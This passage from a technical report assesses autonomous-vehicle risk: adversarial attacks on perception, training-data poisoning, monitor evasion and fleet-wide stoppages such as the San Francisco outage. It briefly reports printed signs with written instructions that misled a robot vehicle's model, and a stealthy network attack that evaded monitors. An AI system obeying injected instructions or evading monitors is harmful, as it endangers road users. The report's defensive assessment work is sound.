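| Altered signs or objects | A misleading sticker | A design that works as the car approaches | Any vulnerable car that passes |
| Sensor spoofing or blinding | A laser aimed at a lidar | Equipment and a suitable position | Usually one or a few |
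| Poisoned training data | Manipulated images in a training set | A way past the developer's data checks | Possibly the whole fleet |
| Network intrusion | False readings on the car's internal network | A way in | One car, or many if they share a secret key |

*Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024) cites a finding that more than 86% of reported attacks on self-driving vehicles targeted perception. That figure mostly reflects what researchers chose to study, so an assessor shouldn't use it to predict what criminals will do.

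Breier and Hou examined ten published hardware attacks on automotive components. In seven, the attacker used a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update mechanism. These results suggest checking such mechanisms before paying for specialist tests of the encryption, although the ten attacks are not a representative sample.

### Hazards and threats side by side

The same weakness in a neural network can cause an accident or be exploited by an attacker. Pavlitska and colleagues therefore combine ISO 26262's hazard analysis with ISO/SAE 21434's threat analysis, and apply both to five weaknesses of neural networks: poor generalisation, inefficiency, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. The table below shows some of their entries, slightly shortened. Controllability comes from the hazard analysis, and the last three columns from the threat analysis.

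| Weakness | Controllability | Threat | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of robustness | C3: no fallback to a driver at Level 4 and above | A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | Medium: needs physical proximity | High |
| Lack of robustness | Same hazard | Manipulated images enter the training data | High: easy injection | High |
| Implausible outputs | C2: driver can possibly regain control | An object that doesn't fit the scene causes a wrong decision | Low: detectable if monitored | Medium |
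| Inefficiency | C3: no timely driver override | Fast-changing scenes slow perception down | Medium: hard to exploit | Medium |

The comparison is useful because the two analyses can produce different priorities. Pavlitska and colleagues rate implausible outputs as having a relatively low safety impact but a higher security risk, since an attacker can provoke them. They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement, unsupported by incident data or a wider panel of experts. Several of the ratings are questionable.

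How easy poisoning is depends on where the training data come from. If a developer trains only on its own fleet's recordings and labels them itself, an outsider might need six months, expert skill, confidential knowledge and a difficult opportunity, for a total of 17 + 6 + 7 + 10 = 40 points, or very low feasibility. If the developer also uses a public image collection that anyone can add to, the total might be 4 + 6 + 0 + 1 = 11, or high feasibility. These invented numbers illustrate why an assessor can't rate poisoning without examining the data supply. Even if an attacker can easily add images, the developer's checks may remove them, or the images may have no effect on the finished network.

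The C2 rating assumes that someone is driving, which may not be the case. Pavlitska and colleagues study Levels 3 and 4, and they correctly note in their robustness entry that a Level 4 vehicle has no driver to fall back on. The same reasoning applies when the vehicle brakes for an obstacle that doesn't exist. Changing the rating to C3, the usual default when nobody is driving, would normally raise the ASIL by one grade.

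The "detectable if monitored" rating gives credit for a monitor that the vehicle may not have. If the vehicle does have one, the assessor still needs evidence that it detects interference by someone trying to evade it.

Pavlitska and colleagues also give medium feasibility to an attack that uses an object the network has never seen, because such objects are rare. Rarity lowers the chance that a vehicle meets the object by accident, but an attacker can put it in the road. The rating should instead depend on how hard it is to find and place an object that the network handles badly.

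### Three methods, three rankings

Chakraborty and Chen, at the University of California, Irvine, estimate how likely someone is to use a given attack in daily life. They surveyed 56 research papers from 2017 to 2023 and sorted the physical attacks on perception into eight types. They rated each type on how easy it is to deploy, how inconspicuous it is and how little it costs. Each rating is worth 1, 2/3 or 1/3, from best to worst for the attacker, and a type's score is the product of its three ratings.

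| Attack type | Ease | Stealth | Low cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image of a road object | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch on an object | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Camouflage over a whole object | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped 3D object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Projected light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Laser or infrared light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
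| Sound aimed at a camera | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

These scores reflect how practical an attack is, which laboratory success rates leave out. A laser may work very well, but Chakraborty and Chen note that the equipment can cost about $10,000, is hard to carry and is visible to everyone on the street. The scores don't include how often an attack works or how much harm it does. A printed image scores 27 times as high as a laser, but that ratio follows from the choice of 1/3 as the lowest value and doesn't mean that a printed image is 27 times as likely.

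A cheaper technique can also raise the score for attacks on a sensor. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports that mirrors disrupted lidar perception on a real vehicle running the Autoware driving system, leading to unsafe control actions. If an assessor rated a mirror as cheap, easy to deploy and moderately inconspicuous, it would score 0.67, the same as a patch. An assessment that covered only lasers would have ranked attacks on lidar near the bottom.

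*Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues, 2025) uses DREAD, which averages five scores: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Its scores run from 1 to 4. A misleading visual pattern gets 3, 4, 4, 4 and 4, for an average of 3.8. "Tampering with the environment", which includes printed images, gets 4, 4, 1, 1 and 4, for an average of 2.8.

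The three methods therefore rank similar threats quite differently. The categories in this table don't match exactly, but they are close enough to compare.

| Threat | Pavlitska and colleagues | Chakraborty and Chen | Wong Paz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image | Not rated separately | 1, first of 8 | 2.8, joint 31st of 42 |
| Misleading patch or sticker | Medium feasibility, high risk | 0.67, second of 8 | 3.8, joint first of 42 |
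| Laser or strong light against a sensor | Not rated separately | 0.04, joint last of 8 | 3.4 for blinding a lidar |
| Poisoned training data | High feasibility, high risk | Outside the study's scope | 3.8, joint first of 42 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the arithmetic. DREAD averages its factors, so high damage can compensate for low exploitability. Chakraborty and Chen multiply theirs, so one low factor greatly reduces the score. The methods also measure different things. A laser could reasonably score high for harm and low for the chance that anyone will use it.

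Other differences are harder to defend. Wong Paz and colleagues give printed images the lowest exploitability score, although Chakraborty and Chen point out that anyone can use them. Data poisoning scores 3.8, while a vaguely defined "machine learning tampering" scores 2.4, the lowest of all 42 threats. There are also arithmetic errors, such as an attack on the car's modem whose scores of 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2 average 3.2 but are reported as averaging 2.6.

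The ISO procedure is probably the best main framework of the three because it keeps impact and feasibility separate until the end. Chakraborty and Chen's scores for ease and stealth could then help an assessor judge which attacks ordinary vandals might try. With any of these rankings, the assessor would still need to test whether the attack works on the car.

### From the laboratory to commercial cars

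Published attacks have worked much less often on commercial cars than in the laboratory. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested three published methods of hiding traffic signs on four recent car models from leading US brands. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limit signs. The researchers prepared each attack using two publicly available networks, without access to the cars' software. They ran each of the 30 combinations of method, network, car and sign three times.

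The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both of which targeted the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when the attacks were transferred to other networks.

The laboratory results also did not predict which attacks would work. The method with the highest published success rate, 89.8%, did not work on any of the cars. The two successful combinations used methods with published rates of 18.9% and 46.1%. An assessor who multiplied every laboratory rate by the same correction factor would have missed the vulnerable car.

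Wang and colleagues suggest that sign memory explains part of the gap. Three of the four cars still remembered a sign a minute after it was hidden, even if it had been visible for only one second. These cars forgot the sign only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to prevent detection at every moment as the car approaches, whereas a false sign has to be detected only once.

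For example, suppose a car remembers any sign it detects and has ten independent chances to detect one. An attack that hides a sign 90% of the time at each chance has a 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% probability of hiding it all ten times. An attack that fools the car with a false sign 10% of the time at each chance has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% probability of working at least once. Memory therefore protects against hidden signs but makes false signs more dangerous. Wang and colleagues calculate that some hiding attacks with apparent success rates of 50% to 90% would succeed 6.6% of the time or less against a system with memory.

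Memory can't be the whole explanation, however, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that was fooled had it. Differences between the cars' networks may matter more.

The tests also have limits as evidence about driverless cars:

- **The cars had drivers.** The tests measured whether a driver-assistance system displayed a sign, not whether a robotaxi stopped for it.
- **They were slow.** At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph. It has more chances to detect the sign at low speed, so a hiding attack might work better in normal traffic.
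- **There were few runs.** Three failures out of three are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63% (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), and three successes with one as low as 37%.

In announcing the research, UC Irvine (2025) warned that such attacks can make cars ignore road commands, brake unexpectedly or speed. These outcomes are possible, but the tests didn't demonstrate them.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection in the perception network had no effect on the complete driving system. An assessor should therefore test the whole vehicle before assuming that a perception failure would cause a crash.

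Newer designs may also be vulnerable to printed signs with written instructions. The Decoder reports that such signs misled a robot vehicle in more than 87% of physical tests. The vehicle's model detected the obstacle and the risk of collision but still classified continuing as safe. The test vehicle was not a commercial car, so the 87% figure can't be used as an estimate for one.

### Credit for defences that an attacker can study

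Developers have three common defences against manipulated inputs. Robust training includes manipulated examples in the training data, so the network learns to handle them. Input filtering is meant to remove or weaken a manipulation before it reaches the network. Sensor cross-checks compare what the camera, lidar and radar detect.

The credit for robust training or filtering depends on how the tester chose the attacks. Suppose a filter stops 90% of published stickers but only 20% of stickers designed to get past it. If half of attackers use the new designs, the filter stops 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55% of attacks. If all attackers copy them, it stops 20%. The assessor should therefore base the credit on the 20%, for the same reason that Breier and Hou rate the attacker who copies a known method.

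Cross-checks work well when an attacker deceives only one sensor. The Drive's *Research shows how self driving AI can be hijacked* quotes Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, describing a two-out-of-three vote between camera, radar and lidar. The vote helps against a false obstacle that only the camera detects, but not against a sign with false wording, because radar and lidar don't read signs. Mobileye also compares new signs with crowdsourced maps and gives less weight to a sign that other drivers ignored. That could help, though the system would need to avoid dismissing a genuine new sign at roadworks.

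An attacker may also deceive two sensors together. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) inserted matching false objects into camera and lidar data from 400 recorded scenes. The perception system accepted 342 of them, or 85.5%. Khan and Hasan changed the data directly, without physical equipment, so this figure doesn't measure how often a roadside attack would succeed. They also copied the objects from real cars and pedestrians in other scenes, which probably made them easier to accept. Still, the experiment shows that agreement between sensors is weak evidence that an object is real if the same person controls both inputs.

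If an attacker can deceive the camera in 10% of attempts and the lidar in 10%, and the two are independent, both fail in 1% of attempts. If the attacker can coordinate the two attacks so that they always succeed together, both sensors fail in 10%. An assessor who assumed independence in the second case would underestimate by a factor of ten how often an attacker can defeat the cross-check between the sensors.

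Monitors on the car's internal network can lose their credit in the same way. In the lane-keeping simulation by ud din and Ahmed, no monitor flagged more than 2.4% of the data during the stealthy attack, compared with a normal false alarm rate of 1%. For each of four cruder attacks, the best monitor flagged between 66% and 100% of the data. The stealthy attacker didn't need to know how the monitors worked.

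The ISO risk value doesn't reflect this difference. One of the standard's example formulas is

R = 1 + I × F,

where I is a number for impact and F a number for feasibility. The stealthy attack and the four cruder ones all have severe impact and high feasibility, so I × F = 4 and each gets R = 5. The proposed correction is

R = 1 + I × F × E,

where E is the share of attacked data that the best monitor misses. For the stealthy attack, E is about 0.98 and the value stays at 4.9. For an attack that sends random readings, E is close to 0 and the value falls to about 1.

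This is an improvement, but an alarm doesn't by itself prevent a crash, especially when false alarms are frequent. At the simulation's 1,000 readings a second, a 1% false alarm rate means about ten false alarms a second. It would be better to define E as the share of attacks that cause harm despite the monitor and the fallback, and to measure it with attackers who try to avoid both.

*Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, scores 30 published defences on adaptability to new threats, real-time capability, interpretability and efficient use of resources. A defence that does well on the last three could have a respectable total and still fail against a new attack, so a developer should probably require a minimum score for adaptability.

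Breier and Hou set a stricter rule for hardware attacks. They give no credit for a description of a countermeasure, and they require test results from production-representative hardware when a successful attack could spread beyond one vehicle or defeat a central security check. They also reopen the decision when someone publishes an attack on a component family that the vehicle uses. A developer could apply the same rule to perception by having testers who know the defence try to defeat it. After a relevant new attack, the developer would withdraw the credit until the testers had repeated the tests.

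## Failures that involve several vehicles

Nearly every estimate so far describes one vehicle at a time. A city with a thousand robotaxis can also have failures that don't show up in the record of any single car. How these failures arise depends on what connects the vehicles.

| What connects the vehicles | Example of a failure | What an assessment of one vehicle misses |
|---|---|---|
| They exchange messages or sensor data | A warning to brake arrives late | The car's safety depends on another vehicle's radio, sensors and brakes |
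| They only react to one another's movements | Two cars each wait for the other to go | The software may behave differently among copies of itself than among human drivers |
| They share software, maps, networks or remote staff | A network failure stops a hundred cars | How many cars fail at the same moment |

### How message delay uses up the gap in a platoon

A platoon is a line of vehicles that drive unusually close together. They can do this because the lead vehicle signals the others by radio when it brakes, so they can respond before their own sensors detect the braking.

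Suppose two trucks drive at 80 km/h, or 22.2 metres per second, with a gap of 10 metres, and both brake at 6 m/s². If the rear truck starts braking τ seconds after the front one, it uses up 22.2 × τ metres of the gap. If the front truck's braking message takes 0.1 seconds to arrive and the rear truck's brakes take another 0.2 seconds to engage, the delay uses up 6.7 metres and leaves 3.3 metres.

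If the front truck sends ten messages a second, each lost message adds a delay of 0.1 seconds, in which the following truck travels 2.2 metres. One loss leaves a gap of 1.1 metres. Two losses in a row bring the total delay to 0.5 seconds. The following truck then needs 11.1 metres, so it hits the front truck at a relative speed of about 11 km/h.

If 1% of messages are lost independently, the chance of losing two given messages in a row is 1 in 10,000. But radio losses often come in bursts, for instance when another vehicle blocks the signal. If the message after a lost one has a 50% chance of being lost too, the chance of losing both rises to 1 in 200.

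The brakes matter as well. If the rear truck manages only 5 m/s², it needs an extra

22.2² / 2 × (1/5 − 1/6) ≈ 8.2 metres,

even with no delay at all. Adding the normal 6.7 metres gives 14.9, so the trucks collide without losing a single message. An assessor who examined each truck separately might reasonably accept both, because the danger lies in the difference between their brakes.

When messages from the truck ahead stop arriving, the rear truck's own sensors may not be enough to prevent a collision. If its radar needs 0.5 seconds to recognise that the truck ahead is braking, and its brakes need another 0.2 seconds, the rear truck needs a gap of 15.6 metres. At a gap of 10 metres, the radar can't prevent a collision. The rear truck therefore has to widen the gap as soon as the messages stop, which takes about four seconds if it drives 5 km/h slower than the truck ahead.

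Hard braking is unlikely to fall within those four seconds by chance. But one event could cause both the radio failure and the braking, such as the front truck hitting debris. The fallback therefore reduces the risk from ordinary radio failures much more than the risk from failures that tend to accompany an emergency.

### Shared perception and false messages

Vehicles can also share what they detect. A car on a side street might report a cyclist to another car whose view is blocked by a parked van. If the cyclist is riding at 20 km/h and the report arrives half a second late, the cyclist will have moved 2.8 metres from the reported position. The receiving car can correct for this if the report has a reliable time stamp and the cyclist keeps a steady course, but not if the cyclist turns or stops.

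A report may also be false, because of a fault or because someone forged it. Rahim, Ali and Barabady (2025), in *Navigating Security and Safety Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, rate several threats to vehicle messages:

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone intercepts and alters messages | Medium | Critical | Immediate action |
| Someone sends forged messages, such as fake traffic signals | Medium | High | High |
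| Someone blocks the channel | Low | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are based on judgement and earlier literature, not experiments. The medium impact rating for blocking messages seems right for a car that uses them only as an extra source of information. It is probably too low for the platoon, where losing two messages was enough to cause a collision. An assessor can't rate the loss of a message without knowing how the vehicle uses it.

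Rahim and colleagues recommend encryption, digital signatures, message authentication codes and monitoring for unusual traffic. A signature shows that a message came from someone with a valid key and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show that the content is true. A properly registered car with a misaligned lidar will sign a false position, and so will a car that an attacker controls.

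Suppose that of 100 false messages, 70 come from outsiders without a key, 20 from cars with faulty sensors and 10 from hijacked cars. Authentication removes the 70. If a plausibility check catches half of the rest, 15 get through. If attackers then learn to send all their messages through hijacked cars, authentication removes none of them.

Plausibility checks let the receiving car reject a report of a truck braking at 30 m/s², or of a vehicle where its own lidar measures empty road. They can't confirm a report of a cyclist hidden behind a van, which is when a report is most useful. Reports from other cars can help, but only if those cars detected the cyclist themselves and aren't just repeating the original message.

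A developer can avoid much of this problem by using shared data only to make the car more cautious. The car slows for a reported cyclist but never treats a report of a clear road as permission to go. A lost message or a false all-clear then leaves the car no worse off than a car without a radio, and the remaining danger is braking for a cyclist who isn't there. A platoon can't follow this rule, because its vehicles rely on the messages to drive closer together than would otherwise be safe.

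### Vehicles that only react to one another

Vehicles can also create a hazard together without exchanging messages. If each car in a line brakes 10% harder than the car ahead, gentle braking at 2 m/s² by the lead car becomes 2 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 5.2 m/s² by the tenth car behind it. In a test with one leader and one follower, the follower would brake at only 2.2 m/s², which would not reveal the problem. The test needs a long line of cars, preferably a mix of automated and human-driven ones.

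Vehicles that run the same software can also get stuck by making the same move at the same time. Suppose two robotaxis arrive together at a narrow stretch of road, and each waits three seconds before trying to go. Both set off, both stop for each other, and both wait three seconds again. A human driver would probably have waved the other car through. If each car chose with equal probability whether to go or wait, one of them would get through on half of the attempts, so the standoff would last two attempts on average.

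Cars can block a street even when each one behaves sensibly. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) mentions a video of three Waymo cars on a residential street. Two appeared to have hit each other, and the third seemed to have stopped when it sensed them. Stopping for an obstruction is correct for a single car, but here it added to the obstruction.

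Clearing a jam of robotaxis may require moving the cars in a particular order. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes robotaxis blocking one another and points out that this is hard to resolve if remote staff treat each car as independent. If five cars stand in a line, a remote assistant has to respond to the front car first, because the rear car is blocked even if it is told that it may proceed.

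### Why averages mislead for a fleet

Suppose each robotaxi has a 1-in-1,000 chance per day of stopping in traffic and needing help. A fleet of 1,000 will have one such stoppage a day on average. If the causes are independent, as with a flat tyre or a broken camera, the daily number is rarely far from one. A day with ten or more would occur about once in 25,000 years.

If the cause is always shared, such as a faulty software update or the loss of the network that links the cars to their operator, no car stops on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 1,000 cars stop on the remaining day. The average is still one stoppage per day, and any single car's record would look the same as if the cars had stopped independently.

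A failure shared by many cars causes very different harm from a single stopped car. Suppose an ambulance can take any of three separate routes to a hospital, each with 20 junctions. One stopped car can block at most one route. If a shared failure blocks 100 of the city's 1,000 junctions at random, each route has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% chance of being blocked somewhere, and there is about a 68% chance that all three are blocked.

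It also takes much longer to learn how often shared failures happen. In a year, the fleet accumulates 365,000 vehicle-days, which is plenty for measuring the rate of flat tyres, but only 365 days on which a failure could stop every vehicle. If none occurs, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that such failures happen less often than about once every 120 days (3/365 per day). Adding more cars doesn't improve this figure, and it increases the number that would stop.

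The injury-rate formula also needs to change, because it multiplies by the probability of a collision. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine may never hit another vehicle, so the formula would give its harm as zero.

### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile phone networks failed too.

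Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the answer before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmations out of caution during its early deployment. They had worked in smaller outages.

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gave this account of the day:

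- **Around noon.** The first dark signals appeared. For several hours the cars crossed them without notable problems.
- **Around 3 p.m.** Waymo began returning some cars to the depot, because its own facilities had lost power.
- **Around 5 p.m.** Requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and remote staff took longer to answer. Some cars stood waiting at dark junctions and added to the congestion.
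- **Around 5:55 p.m.** Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or recall them.
- **The next day.** Service resumed, except in limited areas that still had no power.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car.

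SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. It also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure is evidently the number of stops, not cars. Waymo says that some stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion or another stationary vehicle, and that each stop would have to be reviewed to be sure whether the car needed help.

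According to the city, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services that day. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which was the substation fire that had caused the outage. Yet an assessor looking at individual crossings might have thought the rate of stops tolerable for such an unusual day. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, so even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than 23 stops per 100 crossings, and the true rate is lower.

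The surge in requests also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for police and firefighters, who could have cleared the cars. Waymo acknowledged the delays at a city hearing on 2 March 2026, and SFCTA reports that one response took almost an hour. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote staff it had for each car.

Philip Koopman saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the event an "operational management failure" (Fortune, 2025). That seems mostly right, although the cars were designed to wait for confirmation. Waymo wrote in its filing that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues that the regulator needed to address in that proceeding, which is hard to accept given the delayed ambulance.

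### How a backlog stops the cars

The trouble came on quickly because requests arrived faster than remote staff could handle them. Suppose 30 staff each handle one request a minute, or 1,800 an hour in total. If 10,000 requests arrive each hour, the backlog grows by 8,200 an hour. After the first hour, a new request would wait more than four and a half hours.

A waiting car sends no further requests, so a real fleet's queue would not grow this long, but many of its cars would be stopped. Suppose 800 cars each drive for five minutes on average before needing an answer from staff, who can release 30 cars a minute. In the long run, only 30 × 5 = 150 cars are driving at any time. The other 650 are stopped, and each waits about 650/30 ≈ 22 minutes for every five minutes of driving. If requests arrive at random, half the fleet would be stopped within about five minutes of the surge.

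On a normal day, with one request per hour of driving, the same 800 cars would send about 13 requests a minute, which 30 staff could easily handle. If a tester took one car to a dark traffic light on such a day, the car would get a prompt answer. An assessment that credited remote assistance because of this test would assume that the other 799 cars were not requesting help at the same time.

Hiring enough staff to keep up with the surge in this example would be expensive, because the operator would need more than 130 people on duty. Cutting requests to one per half hour of driving would reduce the load to about 26 requests a minute, which 30 people could just handle, with some delays.

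Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there don't need to request remote confirmation at every dark traffic signal. A sudden rise in these requests also triggers an internal alert. Both changes should help in another power cut. However, the blackout marking has to reach the cars, which may be difficult if phone networks fail again, and it reduces only the requests caused by dark signals.

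Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. This ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how often the cars request help. For *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American companies how often their staff intervene, and none would disclose it.

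Companies are more open about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the remote assistant. Waymo's median one-way latency is 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. Markey's office treats these differences as a safety concern, and they could matter for Tesla, whose remote staff can drive a car directly at up to 10 mph. A tenth of a second hardly matters for a stationary car waiting for advice. The latency figures exclude the wait until a person is free to answer, which can be thousands of times longer.

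Remote staff can also give wrong advice. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, although all seven companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. An assessor should therefore list mistakes by remote staff as a hazard and test whether the car rejects bad advice. Such mistakes are probably more likely when staff are overloaded, since they then have a reason to hurry.

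### Other citywide stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go stopped on roads across Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Most estimates put the number of affected cars at around 100. Smy (2026) puts the local fleet at roughly 1,000. Some cars stopped in the fast lane of busy highways. Semafor's *Major outage hits Chinese robotaxis firm* (2026) cites a report of at least three accidents and adds that some passengers were stuck for 90 minutes.

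Police blamed a "system failure". According to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their minimal risk manoeuvre, a stop on the spot. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports that neither Baidu nor the government had confirmed a cause by late July.

If the explanation is correct, each car did roughly what its designers intended. Stopping in the lane might be an acceptable fallback for one car with a rare fault of its own, but it is a poor response to a lost connection, which can affect every car in the area and may also prevent passengers from calling for help. One passenger reported that calls from the car's emergency button kept disconnecting and that it took more than 20 calls to reach customer service.

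Chinese authorities stopped issuing new robotaxi permits in April and resumed after an industry-wide safety review. Apollo Go returned to three Wuhan districts in early August, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). The same month, the industry ministry released China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Xiao and Ge's *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (2026).

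The standard requires a Level 4 system to manage risks without relying on remote assistance for the driving itself, according to News18a's *China Unveils First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving*. This addresses the dependence that apparently caused trouble in Wuhan. But the requirement applies to each car individually, and a hundred cars could still block a ring road even if each stopped safely without outside help.

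San Francisco had two further stoppages, with different triggers. In one, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a large park, after the fireworks on 4 July. Some ran out of charge and had to be towed (The Machine Record, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, 2026). A flat battery is normally an independent failure, but in a traffic jam it becomes a shared one because many cars are using up their charge in the same queue, and each car that stops slows the queue for the rest.

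Several Waymo cars caused jams on 18 November because they could not get through flooded streets, and the company paused its service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo said it had tracked the approaching storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. This was a sensible precaution because it left fewer cars that could block traffic. It may have kept the disruption smaller than during the December power cut, though the two events are too different for a fair comparison.

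### Treating the fleet as the thing to assess

These events are a reason to add fleet-level entries to the list of hazardous events, such as "more than 20 cars stop in traffic lanes in one district within ten minutes". Waymo already has a release criterion for impeded progress. A limit on simultaneous stops would be stricter than a limit on the average, because a fleet could meet the limit on the average and still have too many cars stop at once.

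To show that it meets such a limit, the operator has to provoke failures rather than wait for them. It could run two tests without putting a car on a public road. In one, it would simulate every car losing its network connection at once and count how many stop in a traffic lane. In the other, it would send its remote staff artificial requests at ten times the usual rate and check whether calls to the firefighters' hotline are still answered.

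Some safeguards limit how many cars a shared cause can affect. If the operator installs a software update on 50 of 1,000 cars and waits a day before updating the rest, a fault that appears within that day stops at most those 50. Staging updates doesn't help with a blackout or a flood, where the operator needs to withdraw cars early or keep them out of certain streets. San Francisco's emergency and fire departments asked Waymo to feed their "avoid the area" notices directly into its software. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company's representative couldn't commit to this at a hearing.

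Reducing the cars' dependence on remote staff also has a drawback. Suppose, for illustration, that asking for confirmation prevents one collision in every 100,000 crossings of a dark junction. Over 7,000 crossings, it would prevent 0.07 collisions on average. An assessor who considers one car at a time will always keep the confirmation, because the wait appears to last only a few seconds. Assessing the whole fleet means weighing those 0.07 collisions against an ambulance that arrives 40 minutes late.

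## Adding up the remaining risk and deciding on release

By this stage the team has an injury rate for some hazardous events and a grade or a feasibility rating for others. It has also identified some fleet-wide failures that no injury rate covers. Someone has to use all of this to decide whether to release the vehicle.

### Why road testing alone can't settle it

The obvious method is to drive the finished car and count injuries. If severe-or-worse injuries occur at a steady rate of λ per hour, the chance of having none in N hours is e^(−λN), which falls to 5% when λN is about 3. After N hours without such an injury, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below

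3/N.

To show a severe-injury rate below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the human rate in BMW's example, the fleet would have to drive 3 / (1.5 × 10⁻⁷) = 20 million hours without a severe injury. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would take five and a half years. Showing fewer than 5 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour would take the same fleet about 164 years.

Even a car whose true severe injury rate is half the limit would probably fail the test, because it would cause 1.5 severe injuries on average in 20 million hours and have only a 22% chance of causing none. A single injury raises the required test time to about 32 million hours.

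Werling and colleagues use a less demanding formula, (failures + 1) / hours, which gives 1/N after N hours without a failure. This is an average over the plausible rates, and there is a 37% chance that the true rate is higher. An average is reasonable for adding up many risks, but a reader who mistakes it for a 95% bound will think the evidence is three times as strong as it is.

Reliance on road testing has been called the "approval trap". The developer builds the car and only then discovers that proving it safe would take years, by which time the software would have changed.

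### Simulating one dangerous situation

BMW instead divides the problem into parts that engineers can measure and calculates the total from them. For the partly blocked lane, the team draws a Bayesian network whose arrows run from the car's speed and the stopped vehicle's position to the three detection distances, then to the collision speed, and finally to the injury.

Most of the traffic variables come from fleet data. In the example, 72% of the stopped vehicles are cars and 28% are trucks. The team also models correlations between the variables, since a vehicle further into the lane tends to have a different sideways offset. The detection distances come from test-track data. In one channel's model, the known factors explain about 48% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale), and the simulation treats the rest as random noise.

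The computer then invents an encounter by drawing a value for each variable, causes before effects. Suppose it draws a speed of 15 m/s (54 km/h), and that the car takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 m/s². Leaving out the margin for control errors, the car needs

15² / (2 × 7) + 15 × 0.5 ≈ 23.6 metres

to stop. Suppose the three channels detect the vehicle at 30, 18 and 12 metres. The first requests braking at 23.6 metres, the second at 18 and the third at 12. Two requests are enough, so the car responds at 18 metres. It covers 7.5 metres before the brakes engage, which leaves 10.5, and it hits the vehicle at

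√(15² − 2 × 7 × 10.5) ≈ 8.8 m/s, or 32 km/h.

The harm depends on the vehicles' masses. If both vehicles weigh the same, each changes speed by about 16 km/h. If the stopped vehicle is a truck ten times as heavy as the car, the car changes speed by 29 km/h. An injury model fitted to accident data converts these speed changes into a probability that someone in either vehicle is badly hurt.

Werling and colleagues repeat this 100,000 times and average the results. The probability of a severe-or-worse injury is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. At 0.02 encounters per hour, that makes

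0.02 × 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

which is more than seven times the human rate for all crashes together. The design fails because of this one event.

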